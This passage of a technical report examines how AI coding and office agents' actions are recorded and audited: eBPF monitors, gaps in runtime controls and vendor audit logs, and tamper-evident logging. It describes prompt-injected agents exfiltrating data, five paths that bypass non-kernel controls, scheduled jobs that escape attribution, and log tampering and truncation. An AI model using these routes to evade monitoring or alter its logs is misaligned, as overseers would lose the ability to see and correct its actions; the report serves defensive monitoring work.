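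Still, endpoint software must observe a command to raise an alert about it, and Fishbein's examples include commands that agents ran through PowerShell. The immediate difficulty for these products is interpreting what they observe. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of all "critical" verdicts after a developer's agent used a Windows utility to set up a shell environment.

Alert counts don't measure how much the tools missed, and none of the three vendors measured it separately. The build.py run might never raise an alert, since it is normal for a Python script on a developer's machine to read a data file and contact a web server. An investigator would then have to search the telemetry for the run, assuming the company had kept that data.

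Endpoint detection can also miss an agent entirely. Canale and Soulis ran an agent inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows, and none of the detectors they tested on the Windows side found it. Fishbein advises running agents in a container or virtual machine, which separates their actions from the user's. But this isolation may also hide the agent's actions from endpoint software unless the company installs a sensor inside.

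Corde's claim is most persuasive if it is about an agent's purpose. Conventional endpoint software can record that the agent's shell ran build.py, but not that the developer had asked the agent only to tidy the repository.

### The three views compared

The table summarizes what each source could contribute to the build.py investigation if the harness stores full content and the endpoint software records file access.

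| Question | Harness log | Network inspection | Endpoint detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was asked? | The developer's request | Nothing without decryption; with it, the prompt sent to the model | Nothing |
| What ran? | `python build.py` and its exit code | With decryption, the command the model proposed | The shell, the script and any programs they started |
| What changed? | Only what the script printed | Nothing on the machine | Files that the script created, changed or deleted |
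| What left? | Nothing, unless the script printed it | Server, time and volume; with decryption, the contents | The process that connected, and the server's address |
| Who authorized it? | The approver, if the harness has a field for this | Nothing reliable | The account, but not the approval |

The last row is the weakest. The endpoint record contains the developer's account because the agent ran under it, so the account name is not evidence that the developer approved the command or knew about it. Giving the agent its own account would at least separate its actions from the developer's, but the record of approval would still have to come from the harness or another system that handled the approval.

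### Watching from the kernel with eBPF

Researchers have tried to combine these views, mostly with eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel (the core of the operating system) without rebuilding it. Linux introduced eBPF in 2014, according to *ProfInfer* (2026), and many monitoring tools now use it.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. An administrator attaches a program to a hook, a point in the kernel tied to an event, such as the start of a process. The kernel loads the program only after verifying that it will finish and access memory safely. The program then runs each time the event occurs. It can keep information between events in tables called maps, and it sends its records to an ordinary program for storage and analysis.

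For build.py, the useful hooks are those for starting a program, opening a file and connecting to a server. Every ordinary program has to go through the kernel to do these things, whether or not its developer added any recording code. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) also points out that a compromised agent has more difficulty tampering with the monitoring code, because that code runs in the kernel, separately from the agent's process.

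That protection depends on the agent's privileges. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel, the eBPF system and the program that loads the monitor are trustworthy, and that the agent has not gained control of the kernel. A company that lets its coding agent run commands as administrator cannot safely assume this, because an administrator can usually stop the monitor.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) notes that kernel events cover most of the routes by which an agent can act, but do not identify the tool or session and are mixed with events from unrelated programs. A joined record therefore needs some way to connect an event such as `open customers.csv` to the model's proposal.

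### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gets both kinds of information from outside the harness. It attaches eBPF probes to the encryption and decryption functions in common libraries such as OpenSSL. The probes copy the harness's prompts just before encryption and the model's replies just after decryption. This needs no proxy or substitute certificate, so certificate pinning does not interfere, but it does require a probe on the library that the harness uses.

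Other probes record processes, file access and connections. AgentSight then links the two streams with three tests:

- **Process lineage:** whether the process descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** whether the action came within a short window after a model reply, set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Argument matching:** whether a command, file name or web address in the reply also appears in the action.

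The start of build.py could pass all three tests because the process descends from the harness, it would start almost immediately after the reply, and the reply contains the command. The upload is harder to link to the agent. It might come a second or two later, and neither customers.csv nor the server's address appeared in the model's reply, so only lineage would connect it. Approval prompts also weaken the timing test. If the developer took ten seconds to approve the command, even the start of the script would fall outside the window.

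Finally, AgentSight passes the linked events to a second language model, which checks them for suspicious behaviour. In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The project's documentation directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent followed them, reading `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts, and sending it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37. The second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated task.

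This is close to the build.py case and shows that the joined record can contain the relevant evidence. But it is a single staged attack, and the paper does not report how often the second model raises false alarms on ordinary work or misses a better-disguised theft.

To measure how much AgentSight slows an agent, the researchers ran Claude Code on three programming tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% longer with it, an average of 2.9%. With so few runs, chance could account for some of this. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured AgentSight on three tasks of their own in *AgentLoupe*, with five runs each, and found slowdowns of 1.7% to 4.5%. The similar results suggest that AgentSight slows this kind of work only modestly.

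Bao and colleagues also describe an attack that AgentSight's method should miss. A compromised agent writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. An hour later the system's scheduler, which is not a descendant of the agent, starts the script, and the script connects to the attacker. Neither the lineage test nor the timing test would link that connection to the agent.

Their own tool, AgentLoupe, labels each exchange with the model and attaches the label in the kernel to the processes, files and connections that follow from it. When the scheduler opened the script, the label passed from the file to the new process, so AgentLoupe could trace the connection back to the original request. The tool added 4.5% to 8.0% to running time on the three ordinary tasks. The researchers have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or miss related activity. They inferred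 AgentSight's failure from its design and leave a direct comparison of the two tools on such attacks to future work.

### Agent-Warden

Cui and colleagues' system, Agent-Warden, also follows actions through files, but makes no attempt to read the prompts. It begins by marking the agent's process and then applies four rules:

- **Starting a process:** a new process inherits its parent's mark.
- **Writing a file:** a marked process passes its mark to any file it writes.
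- **Reading a file:** an unmarked process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- **Ending a process:** when a marked process ends, its parent becomes associated with it.

Suppose build.py had copied customers.csv to a shared folder instead of uploading it, and a nightly backup program had found the copy. The harness would pass its mark to the shell and then to the script, the script would mark the copy, and the backup program would get the mark when it read the copy. An investigator could then connect the backup program to the agent, even though the agent's run had ended hours earlier.

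In the researchers' test of Agent-Warden, a script started by an agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an independent program later read the file. Langfuse, a tool for tracing events inside an application, recorded the agent's part but nothing by the independent program, which had no tracing code. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two machines and two ways of storing the marks. The system handles this scenario reliably, but every run repeated the same planned sequence, so the test reveals little about how it would handle unpredictable agents.

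Agent-Warden slowed a synthetic workload of process and file operations by 0.2% on one machine with one storage method, and by up to 3.5% on the other machine. Its records cover less than AgentSight's. It does not currently record network connections, so it would capture build.py's file activity but miss the upload. It also misses some less common ways of reading and writing files, and the marks on files can disappear when the computer restarts or runs short of memory.

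The rules may also mark too much. A program that reads one marked file passes the mark to every file it writes afterwards, including files that have nothing to do with the agent. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for ending processes can associate a parent with output it never used. A mark therefore means the agent could have influenced something, which is a good reason to investigate but not proof that it did.

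### ExecWeave

Wong and Chen are more cautious about such links. They argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an admitted gap, and their system, ExecWeave, is designed to leave uncertain cases unresolved. It stores the agent's records separately from the operating system's and displays both in a graph where each connection records the evidence for it.

To link a tool call to a process, ExecWeave searches for processes whose program name or arguments fit the command. The search starts when the agent announces the command and lasts at most three seconds by default, ending earlier if the tool call finishes or another command follows. If exactly one process fits, ExecWeave adds a link and labels it as inferred and not causal. If several fit, it adds no link. For example, if two agents in the same run both started `python build.py` at about the same time, both processes would fit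 each command, so ExecWeave would link neither.

This rule fails when one of the candidates is missing from the record. If ExecWeave observed only one of the two scripts, that script would look like a unique match, and the link could attribute the action to the wrong agent. Wong and Chen reproduced this error by deliberately removing the true process from their test data. They found that a simpler rule, based only on the program's file path, did as well as their full method on the same tests.

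ExecWeave's portable version, which supports Windows and macOS as well as Linux, can miss short-lived processes because it checks at intervals which processes are running instead of receiving every event from the kernel. In Linux tests with processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds, it detected 18 of 30 when checking every 20 milliseconds and none when checking every 500. It would probably detect a script that ran for two seconds, like build.py, but might miss a small helper program that the script used to send the file. It also records file changes without identifying the process responsible. A separate Linux version follows system calls and can attribute supported file and network activity to a process.

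The portable version was also far slower than the eBPF systems. It increased the running time of three test programs by 62.3% to 408.8%. All three worked heavily with files and processes, and the largest increase was for a program that normally finished in under a tenth of a second. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model might slow down less, but the researchers did not measure this.

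ExecWeave's one test with a real agent framework used AutoGen and a small model on the same computer. ExecWeave recorded four requests to the model and four replies, observed the connection to the model's server, and linked the agents to the framework's process. The test showed that the parts work together, but not how accurate the links would be in a busy system with many agents and commands.

### Effects on remote services

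None of these systems can record what an action does on a server that the company does not monitor. Wong and Chen point out that local evidence can establish a call to a remote MCP server but not what that server did in response. If an agent asks a remote email service to delete a thousand messages, the endpoint record may contain only an encrypted connection to the service, much like the connection for reading a single message. A probe on the encryption library or a decrypting proxy could recover the request and the reply, but confirming that the messages were deleted would require the email service's own records.

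## Which agent actions still go unrecorded?

Harness logs, network inspection and endpoint detection all miss some of what an agent does. Runtime controls, such as gateways, check an agent's actions against a policy while it works, and Toyoda and colleagues designed guardscope to measure the gaps these controls leave. A control usually records each decision it makes, so it has no record of actions that never reach it.

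### What guardscope measured

The researchers identified 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as calling a tool through a gateway, starting a program, connecting directly to a server or giving a job to the system's scheduler. They also defined eight designs, which differ in where the control is placed and which traffic the company blocks or sends through it.

guardscope classes an action as "checked" if it crosses a point where the control can evaluate it, and as "bypassed" if it takes effect without crossing one. It uses "prevented" for actions that something other than the policy stops, such as a firewall that blocks direct connections. The table counts the paths in each class, according to the researchers' analysis of the designs. All other paths bypass the control.

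| Where the control sits | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for tool calls over HTTP | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with direct connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same again, with local tool servers behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Inside the harness (three designs) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| In the kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers then tested the designs with real controls, including a gateway from Microsoft. guardscope replayed the same 15 actions each time, without a model, so that every run was identical. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action to show that it was working. Tracee, an eBPF sensor, recorded kernel events independently, and guardscope compared them with the control's records. The researchers ran every design with the Pi harness. They repeated the simplest gateway design with OpenClaw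 and got the same counts.

The controls inside the harness checked all seven tool calls in the test but missed the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and reading credentials. ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight, but its hooks do not cover tool calls or one kind of network message. Together, the two kinds of control would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, missing only the network message. The researchers recommend combining them but did not test the combination.

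The paper's main finding is that five of the 15 paths bypass every design except the one in the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness's own process performs directly
- requests that go through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs given to a scheduler or another system service
- background processes that keep running after the tool call has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

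The count gives every path the same weight, however rarely agents use it, so it does not mean that a third of agents' actions go unrecorded. The tests covered only four of the 15 paths, including just the first of these five, so the rest of the finding depends on the researchers' analysis.

An action that bypasses a control may still leave a record elsewhere. Tracee recorded kernel events for such actions in the tests, and a harness can log the tool call that led to one. The paper's example of the first path is Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files. A harness can easily record calls to these tools, even if no control inspects the file operation that follows. However, the finding implies that a company cannot close these five gaps by adding more gateways or more checks in the harness.

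### Do controls at different points decide alike?

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested whether different controls apply a policy in the same way, as a company using several of them will expect. The test used Oathpost, a system that Shaw also built. Oathpost can intercept a call in a wrapper inside the agent's code, at a gateway in front of an MCP server, at a network proxy, or in a coding agent's hook. All four send the call to the same decision service, which writes the audit record.

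Shaw prepared 1,540 test cases and compared the results from the other three points with the wrapper's. Each run included 1,865 comparisons in which the other point could carry the case and obtained a decision. The decision, the reasons and the audit record matched in all of them.

In five cases, the hook never consulted the decision service because a preliminary size check could not process the very large whole numbers they contained. In a fail-closed session, the hook refused the call for lack of a decision but left no decision record. In a fail-open session, the default, it did not stop the call and only added one to a count of missing records. Shaw tested the hook without a real coding agent, whose own permission check might still have stopped the call.

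The gateway could not carry 1,195 of the cases, the hook 1,188 and the proxy 367. Most of the cases at the gateway and the hook result from how Shaw set up the tests. Limits of the product itself account for 317 cases at the gateway, 331 at the hook and all 367 at the proxy. For example, none of the three can pass on when a caller's credential expires.

Missing information can also make a rule ineffective. If a company restricts which servers its agents may contact, but its MCP gateway does not send the destination with each call, Oathpost's decision service marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call. The audit record includes the "not applicable" result, but an auditor who looks only at the final decision would think the call had passed the restriction.

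Shaw also removed the arguments from requests to see whether Oathpost's tests would notice. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, and the tests detected the loss only by comparing the recorded request with the original. A correct decision therefore doesn't guarantee that the audit record contains what the agent asked to do. Shaw examined only one system, so other products may differ.

### Child processes and generated scripts

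In guardscope's terms, a control inside the harness would check the start of build.py. The paper treats a child process's operations as covered by that check if the process finishes before the tool call does. The script's read of customers.csv would therefore count as checked, even though the control evaluated only the command `python build.py`. The upload would bypass the control because it is a direct network connection. A gateway would stop it only if the company also blocked direct connections.

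Endpoint or kernel records can fill much of this gap. They are most useful for background processes and scheduled jobs, because the harness's log may end when the agent starts or submits them.

An investigator also needs a script's text to find out what it was meant to do. Agents often write scripts themselves, and the log will contain the text if the agent used a file-writing tool and the harness stores full content. Otherwise, the text may still be in version control or a backup. Without a copy, the remaining records can show which files the script opened and where it connected, but not its instructions or what it calculated in memory.

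### Agents that the company did not approve

An employee can install an agent without telling anyone, and any log it keeps may exist only on that employee's computer. The company first has to discover that the agent exists. Microsoft reports that its Defender security products can now find more than 20 supported local agents on Windows and macOS, along with settings such as automatic approval of tool calls. The search covers only those supported agents, and only on machines enrolled in Defender.

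Finding an agent is easier than recording what it does. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), a guide from the security company Compass Security, lists four local agents that Defender can monitor as they run: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. Defender gets the details through hooks that these agents provide. Monitoring also requires a Windows machine with Microsoft's beta updates and Defender as the active antivirus program. Appel, who writes a technical blog about Microsoft's security products, advises against using the beta updates widely, so a company that follows this advice can run a trial but cannot monitor all its machines.

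Defender also covers some cloud agents. Scalzi lists those made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry and Copilot's Agent Builder, and outside agents built with the developer kit for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. The list omits Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot because Microsoft operates them and records their activity in Purview, its compliance service.

Licences create further gaps. Scalzi warns that companies may need the Agent 365 add-on or the more comprehensive E7 plan. Appel's list of licences for monitoring local agents is longer and includes Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 and Microsoft 365 E5, so a company could be entitled to monitor its coding agents but not its cloud agents. Even with Agent 365, real-time protection covers only tool calls that go through Microsoft's Work IQ service or through tools the customer has registered, according to Trent,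 a commentator on Microsoft security.

If Defender does not support an agent, the company still has ordinary process and network records. Microsoft's audit log can also include employees' use of outside AI applications, but only if the company turns on pay-as-you-go billing. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days. If a homemade agent uses a model on the same computer and keeps no log, no other record contains the user's request or shows which actions the user approved.

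### Agents on personal machines

If the employee runs the agent on a home computer, the company loses most of these records too, because the computer is not enrolled in Defender and its traffic does not pass through the company's proxy. The vendor may have a full transcript, but the company cannot access it if the employee pays for the agent privately. If the employee uses a work account, the vendor's export may include the session even when it ran on a home computer.

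The company's own services are then the most useful source. If the agent downloaded customers.csv from the company's file store, the store can record the account, the file and the time, but not what happened to the file next. The company can learn whether the agent deleted or uploaded it only if somebody examines the home computer or the file turns up elsewhere.

### Browser agents in a user's session

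Some agents operate a web browser in which the user has already logged in to email, shops or company systems. If an agent orders 500 chairs from a supplier's website through a purchasing manager's session, the website's log attributes the order to the manager, just as it would if the manager had clicked the button. Endpoint software may record only that the browser connected to the website.

The agent's own record of its clicks could settle this, but vendors have not always provided one. OpenAI's Atlas browser, launched in 2025, included an agent mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, Atlas produced no logs for the company's Compliance API, which customers use to export records for audits. It also sent no data to customers' security monitoring systems or to the tools lawyers use to search for evidence. OpenAI told businesses not to use Atlas with regulated or confidential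 data.

*OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Atlas would close on 9 August and that its agent features would move to the ChatGPT desktop app. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) adds that some would move to a Google Chrome extension. OpenAI now lets administrators control how its agents use websites and desktop applications. These controls can prevent some unwanted actions, but a policy that lets an agent use a supplier's website does not show who placed an order there.

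If the agent's clicks were never logged or exported, an investigator can only look for indirect signs that an agent was involved, such as an order completed faster than a person could type. The website's log is still good evidence that the order was placed, but not reliable evidence of who or what placed it.

### Agents on a vendor's servers

A customer normally cannot install a sensor on the vendor's servers, so the customer depends on the logs the vendor exports. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, a guide to importing these logs, gives the example of Codex tasks started from the web, which produce no telemetry on the customer's machines. The logs arrive after the event, so the customer can use them to investigate a task but not to block it.

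OpenAI offers this export only to Enterprise and Edu customers and retains the logs for 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. A company that discovers a leak after six weeks will have the relevant logs only if it downloaded them in time. *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in April that the export omits Codex sessions signed in with an API key, which automated systems often use. The export also excludes software that a company builds on OpenAI's models, according to the security vendor Enkrypt AI.

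The compliance logs for ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for delegating tasks to agents, contain prompts and responses but not files, actions or tool calls, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work*. Enkrypt AI, however, lists tool calls from Codex, another OpenAI product, among the data it can import. The two vendors could both be right, since they describe different products. A company should run a test task in each product it uses and check what appears in the export.

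In March 2026, Anthropic warned on its help page for Cowork, its agent for office work, that Cowork activity was missing from audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports, and told companies not to enable it for regulated work. Anthropic has since announced, in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, transcripts of prompts, responses and tool activity for both products. The feature is in beta for Enterprise customers and excludes Claude Code on the web or through Anthropic's developer platform, as well as sessions run on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

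Customers on the Team or Enterprise plan can also stream Cowork's events to their own systems, but only after an administrator enters an address for the data. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs by default. Administrators can add this content for sessions started from the desktop app, but not for scheduled tasks in the cloud or sessions started on the web or a phone.

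Enterprise customers can get the missing content for web and phone sessions from the new transcripts, but Team customers cannot, because Anthropic does not offer them the Compliance API. Unlike OpenTelemetry's standard fields, the event stream records whether the user approved an action, rejected it, or had already given permission.

The older audit-log export covers 180 days, but it is no substitute because Anthropic includes only the identifiers of chats, not their titles or content.

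The best independent evidence of a cloud agent's actions comes from the services it used. GitHub can record changes to a repository, and Google Drive can record changes to a file. Harmonic Security considers such logs mandatory, but they do not cover files that the agent read or altered only inside the vendor's temporary environment. If the vendor neither exported nor kept a record of those operations, the customer cannot reconstruct them once the environment is gone.

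### The missing Copilot entries of 2025

Even when a vendor provides an audit log, it can be missing entries. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search and summarize a company's documents. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how the log sometimes omitted a file that Copilot had used. This happened when Copilot summarized the file without linking to it, either at a user's request or by chance.

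Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which classified it as "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Microsoft did not assign it a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, and told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix on 22 August by asking Copilot to find and summarize a document without linking to it. This time the audit record listed the files. The test confirms that Microsoft fixed the reported problem, but one request cannot show that the log is complete in other situations. Microsoft's current documentation describes a field for every resource Copilot accessed, including its name, location and whether Copilot read or changed it.

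The fix does not make older logs reliable. Pistachio warns that any organization that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may have an incomplete log. If a company is investigating a leak from July 2025, for example, someone may have opened a file through Copilot even if the log doesn't show it.

The usual log of file access would not have helped, because Microsoft deliberately records Copilot's use of a file as a Copilot interaction, not as user access. The separate compliance record in the user's mailbox is a better source. Office 365 for IT Pros could recover Copilot's full response from it, and an investigator could compare an old response with the files it might have come from. If the company has deleted those records, it probably can't identify the missing files.

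### Tool servers run by third parties

Many agents use tools that another company operates, such as an invoicing service connected through MCP. A gateway or the harness can record each tool call and the reply, but MCP also allows other kinds of exchange, such as reading a document from the server without making a tool call. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that a gateway checks such requests only if it is set up to do so.

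The server can also send requests to the harness, for example asking it to run a prompt through the model or ask the user a question. These requests take one of the five paths that bypass every design below the kernel. A kernel sensor could record the traffic but not the content of the requests. The harness's developers could log the full text when the harness receives each request.

The customer depends on the invoicing service's own records to learn what happens after a call arrives. Those records may also show whether an employee of the service later opened the customer's data. If the service passed the data to a subcontractor, the customer would need the subcontractor's records too, but may not know that the subcontractor exists.

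### Handovers between organisations

Records are harder to connect when an agent at one company gives work to an agent at another. Suppose a manager tells a purchasing agent to spend no more than £20,000 on chairs, and the agent places the order with a supplier's sales agent. The buyer's log may contain the limit while the supplier's log contains an order for £30,000. An investigator needs both logs and the exact message that passed between the agents to find where the error arose.

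Some systems are designed to send the chain of authority with the request, so the supplier can record which agent placed the order and for whom. Shaw's study shows how easily that information can disappear. Oathpost's proxy and hook cannot carry such a chain. Its MCP gateway can read one, but none of the tests sent one through it.

Shaw also removed a field from the requests that the gateway and the proxy build. The field identifies the source of a caller's authority. Oathpost's standard tests did not detect the change, although some of Shaw's additional cases did. A faulty update could therefore have passed the standard tests while leaving this information out of every new record.

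If both companies keep the complete message and a shared identifier, they can compare their records of the handover. If the supplier kept only the final order, it cannot show whether the buyer's agent mentioned the £20,000 limit. Even a complete chain of authority contains only information supplied by the sending system, so the supplier would need separate proof that the manager had authorized the purchase.

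## How do hash chains and Merkle trees expose an altered log?

After the harness writes an entry, the entry has to stay unchanged until somebody needs it. In the build.py case, the log might sit on a disk for months before the customer's records appear for sale, and several people and programs could change it in the meantime.

### Who could alter a stored log

An intruder usually wants to remove the evidence of the break-in. A malicious tool can alter the log if its account has write permission. The agent can also alter it, for example when it follows instructions hidden in a web page or deletes old files to free up space. An administrator can change any file on the machine and switch off most of its protections. The company that owns the log can do all of this and may also hold every secret key the logging system has ever used.

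Any of them could make five kinds of change:

- edit an entry, for example by turning `python build.py` into `python test.py`
- delete the entry for the script
- insert an approval that nobody gave
- reorder two entries, so that an approval given after the command appears to come before it
- cut off the end of the log, so that it stops before the script ran

Agents' logs are often easy to alter. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents, which run on a user's own machine and accept third-party add-ons. It reports that most such agents log to a simple JSON file, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

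The researchers then tried to tamper with each agent's log, using only messages sent to the agent over a chat service. This worked against OpenClaw, against IronClaw, whose developers had made security a main design goal, and against NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. It failed against Nanobot. The researchers used an eBPF monitor to confirm what had happened on the machine, and they counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. The test therefore shows that three of the logs could be tampered with under mostly default settings, but not how often the attack would work.

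### Preventing changes and detecting them

A company can try to prevent changes to the log by letting only the harness write to it, or by having Linux mark the file as append-only. These measures would stop many malicious tools, but an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can remove the restrictions.

Write-once storage is harder to defeat because the device itself prevents overwriting. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, cite recordable CDs and paper printouts as examples, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A modern version is HardLog, which sends records of important system calls (programs' requests to the kernel) to a small separate computer. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe it as a complement to software,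 because software alone cannot stop an intruder from wiping a disk.

Tamper-evident logging needs no special hardware, but it only detects changes and cannot restore an entry that somebody has changed or deleted.

### A hash chain with four entries

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it. If e_i is the i-th entry, h_i its fingerprint, H the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, the rule is:

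```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
```

The first entry has no predecessor, so the system uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose the coding agent's log has four entries (the fingerprints are invented and shortened):

```
      entry                       fingerprint
e1    read   README.md            h1 = H(0000 || e1) = 4c1e
e2    shell  python build.py      h2 = H(4c1e || e2) = 91d7
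e3    edit   README.md            h3 = H(91d7 || e3) = e05a
e4    shell  git commit           h4 = H(e05a || e4) = 7b32
```

To check the log, a reader recalculates each fingerprint from the entry and the stored fingerprint before it, then compares the result with the stored one. If an administrator changes entry 2 to `python test.py`, the reader's calculation gives c8f4, which does not match the stored 91d7. The administrator can replace 91d7 with c8f4, but entry 3 then fails, because its stored fingerprint depended on 91d7. Each repair moves the mismatch along by one entry:

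| What the administrator has rewritten | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| The text and h2 | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| The text, h2 and h3 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| The text, h2, h3 and h4 | passes | passes | passes | passes |

After the last repair, every check passes. Calculating the fingerprints requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can make these repairs, and a computer can recalculate the fingerprints of a million short entries in seconds. The only lasting sign is that the chain now ends in a different fingerprint, say 5d10 instead of 7b32. A reader can detect this by comparing it with an earlier copy of the final fingerprint, so somebody outside the administrator's control needs to keep that copy.

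Deleting, inserting or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way. For example, if the administrator removes entry 2, entry 3 follows the hash 4c1e instead of 91d7, and its check fails.

Deleting entries from the end of a log leaves the rest of the hash chain valid. If the administrator deletes entries 2, 3 and 4, entry 1 still passes its check, and the administrator has no hashes to recalculate. A reader with no other information cannot tell this log from one in which the agent read a file and stopped.

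Signatures don't help if the harness keeps its private key on the same machine, because an administrator can use the key to sign the rebuilt chain.

### One fixed sequence of bytes

A hash function operates on bytes, so the JSON records `{"tool":"shell","exit":0}` and `{"exit":0,"tool":"shell"}` have different hashes even though most programs treat them as equivalent. If a database returns an entry's fields in a different order, an unaltered log will fail its check. Bindschaedler and colleagues list two more causes of such false alarms in JSON. Programs can write the same number in several ways, and Unicode can represent some characters, such as "é", in more than one way.

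The opposite mistake, giving two different entries the same fingerprint, is more dangerous. Suppose a logger joins the fields of an entry without marking where each one ends. It would hash `dev120` both when the user `dev1` deletes 20 files and when the user `dev12` deletes 0 files. Somebody could then replace one entry with the other, and every fingerprint would still match.

To avoid both problems, a logger needs a canonical encoding, which gives each entry exactly one sequence of bytes and never gives two different entries the same sequence. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a deterministic form of CBOR, a compact binary format, with fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers. A logger can also keep the exact bytes it hashed, so a reader doesn't have to reconstruct them.

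### Keys that change after every entry

A log has forward security if an intruder who takes full control of the machine on Friday cannot rewrite Monday's entries. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee's 1997 work with first defining this property for audit logs. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a way to achieve it that takes little computation.

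Their method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that can be calculated only with a secret key. Unlike a digital signature, a MAC has no public key, so a reader needs the same secret to check it. The logging machine begins by sharing a starting key, here called A1, with a trusted machine somewhere else. For each entry, it then takes three steps:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
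2. It uses the current key to calculate a MAC of the new fingerprint and stores the MAC with the entry.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one and permanently erases the current key.

In the four-entry example, A1 protects the first entry and A2 protects the second, for build.py. An intruder who takes over after entry 4 finds only A5. The intruder can calculate A6 from A5, but recovering A2 would require reversing the hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The intruder can therefore rebuild the hash chain around a false entry 2 but cannot produce a matching MAC. The trusted machine can calculate every key from A1, so it can check every entry. Schneier and Kelsey also derive a separate encryption key for each entry from the same sequence, which prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

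The method depends on erasing the old keys completely. If a backup or snapshot of the machine contains A2, an intruder who finds it can calculate the later keys and forge everything from entry 2 onwards. An entry that the machine is writing during the break-in may also be exposed, because the machine has not yet erased its key.

Nothing protects entries written after the break-in, because the intruder can then make the machine write anything with valid keys. Schneier and Kelsey therefore suggest that the logging machine contact the trusted machine more often when the risk is higher. If intruders might take over the logging machine every minute, it should send its entries away at least that often. If a fast and reliable connection is always available, the machine can send each entry as it is created, and the method becomes unnecessary.

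Forward security also does little to stop the log's owner from tampering with it. If the company that ran build.py controls the trusted machine as well, it has A1 and can forge the entire log.

### Cutting off the end

Schneier and Kelsey write that the trusted machine will detect deleted entries at its next contact with the logging machine. Ma and Tsudik disagree, because the trusted machine has no record of how many entries the log should contain. They call deleting the most recent entries a truncation attack, and point out that it is a natural choice for an intruder because those entries record the break-in.

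Both positions are partly right. Suppose the intruder has A5 and deletes entries 2, 3 and 4. Without A2, the intruder can neither write a new second entry nor add the special entry that properly closes a log in Schneier and Kelsey's design. But if the logging machine appears to have crashed after entry 1, the trusted machine receives a short log with no invalid entries. It could detect the gap if the logger wrote entries at a fixed rate, but most loggers write only when something happens.

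Ma and Tsudik found another weakness, which they call delayed detection. Someone who reads the log while it is still on the compromised machine has to ask the trusted machine to verify it. In Schneier and Kelsey's procedure, the trusted machine checks only the MAC on the last entry. An intruder with A5 can alter entry 2, rebuild the hash chain and add a fifth entry with a valid MAC. The trusted machine then accepts entry 5, although the MACs on entries 2, 3 and 4 no longer match. It would discover the change only when it received the whole log and checked every MAC.

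As a remedy, Ma and Tsudik have the logger add each new entry's MAC to a single combined MAC, then erase the separate one. An intruder who wants to remove entries 2, 3 and 4 would have to take their MACs out of the combined MAC, but the machine no longer has those MACs or the keys to recalculate them. The logging program syslog-ng has a comparable feature, which, according to linuxmanpag.es' *secure logging*, repeatedly applies a MAC to the complete log and keeps the result in a separate file.

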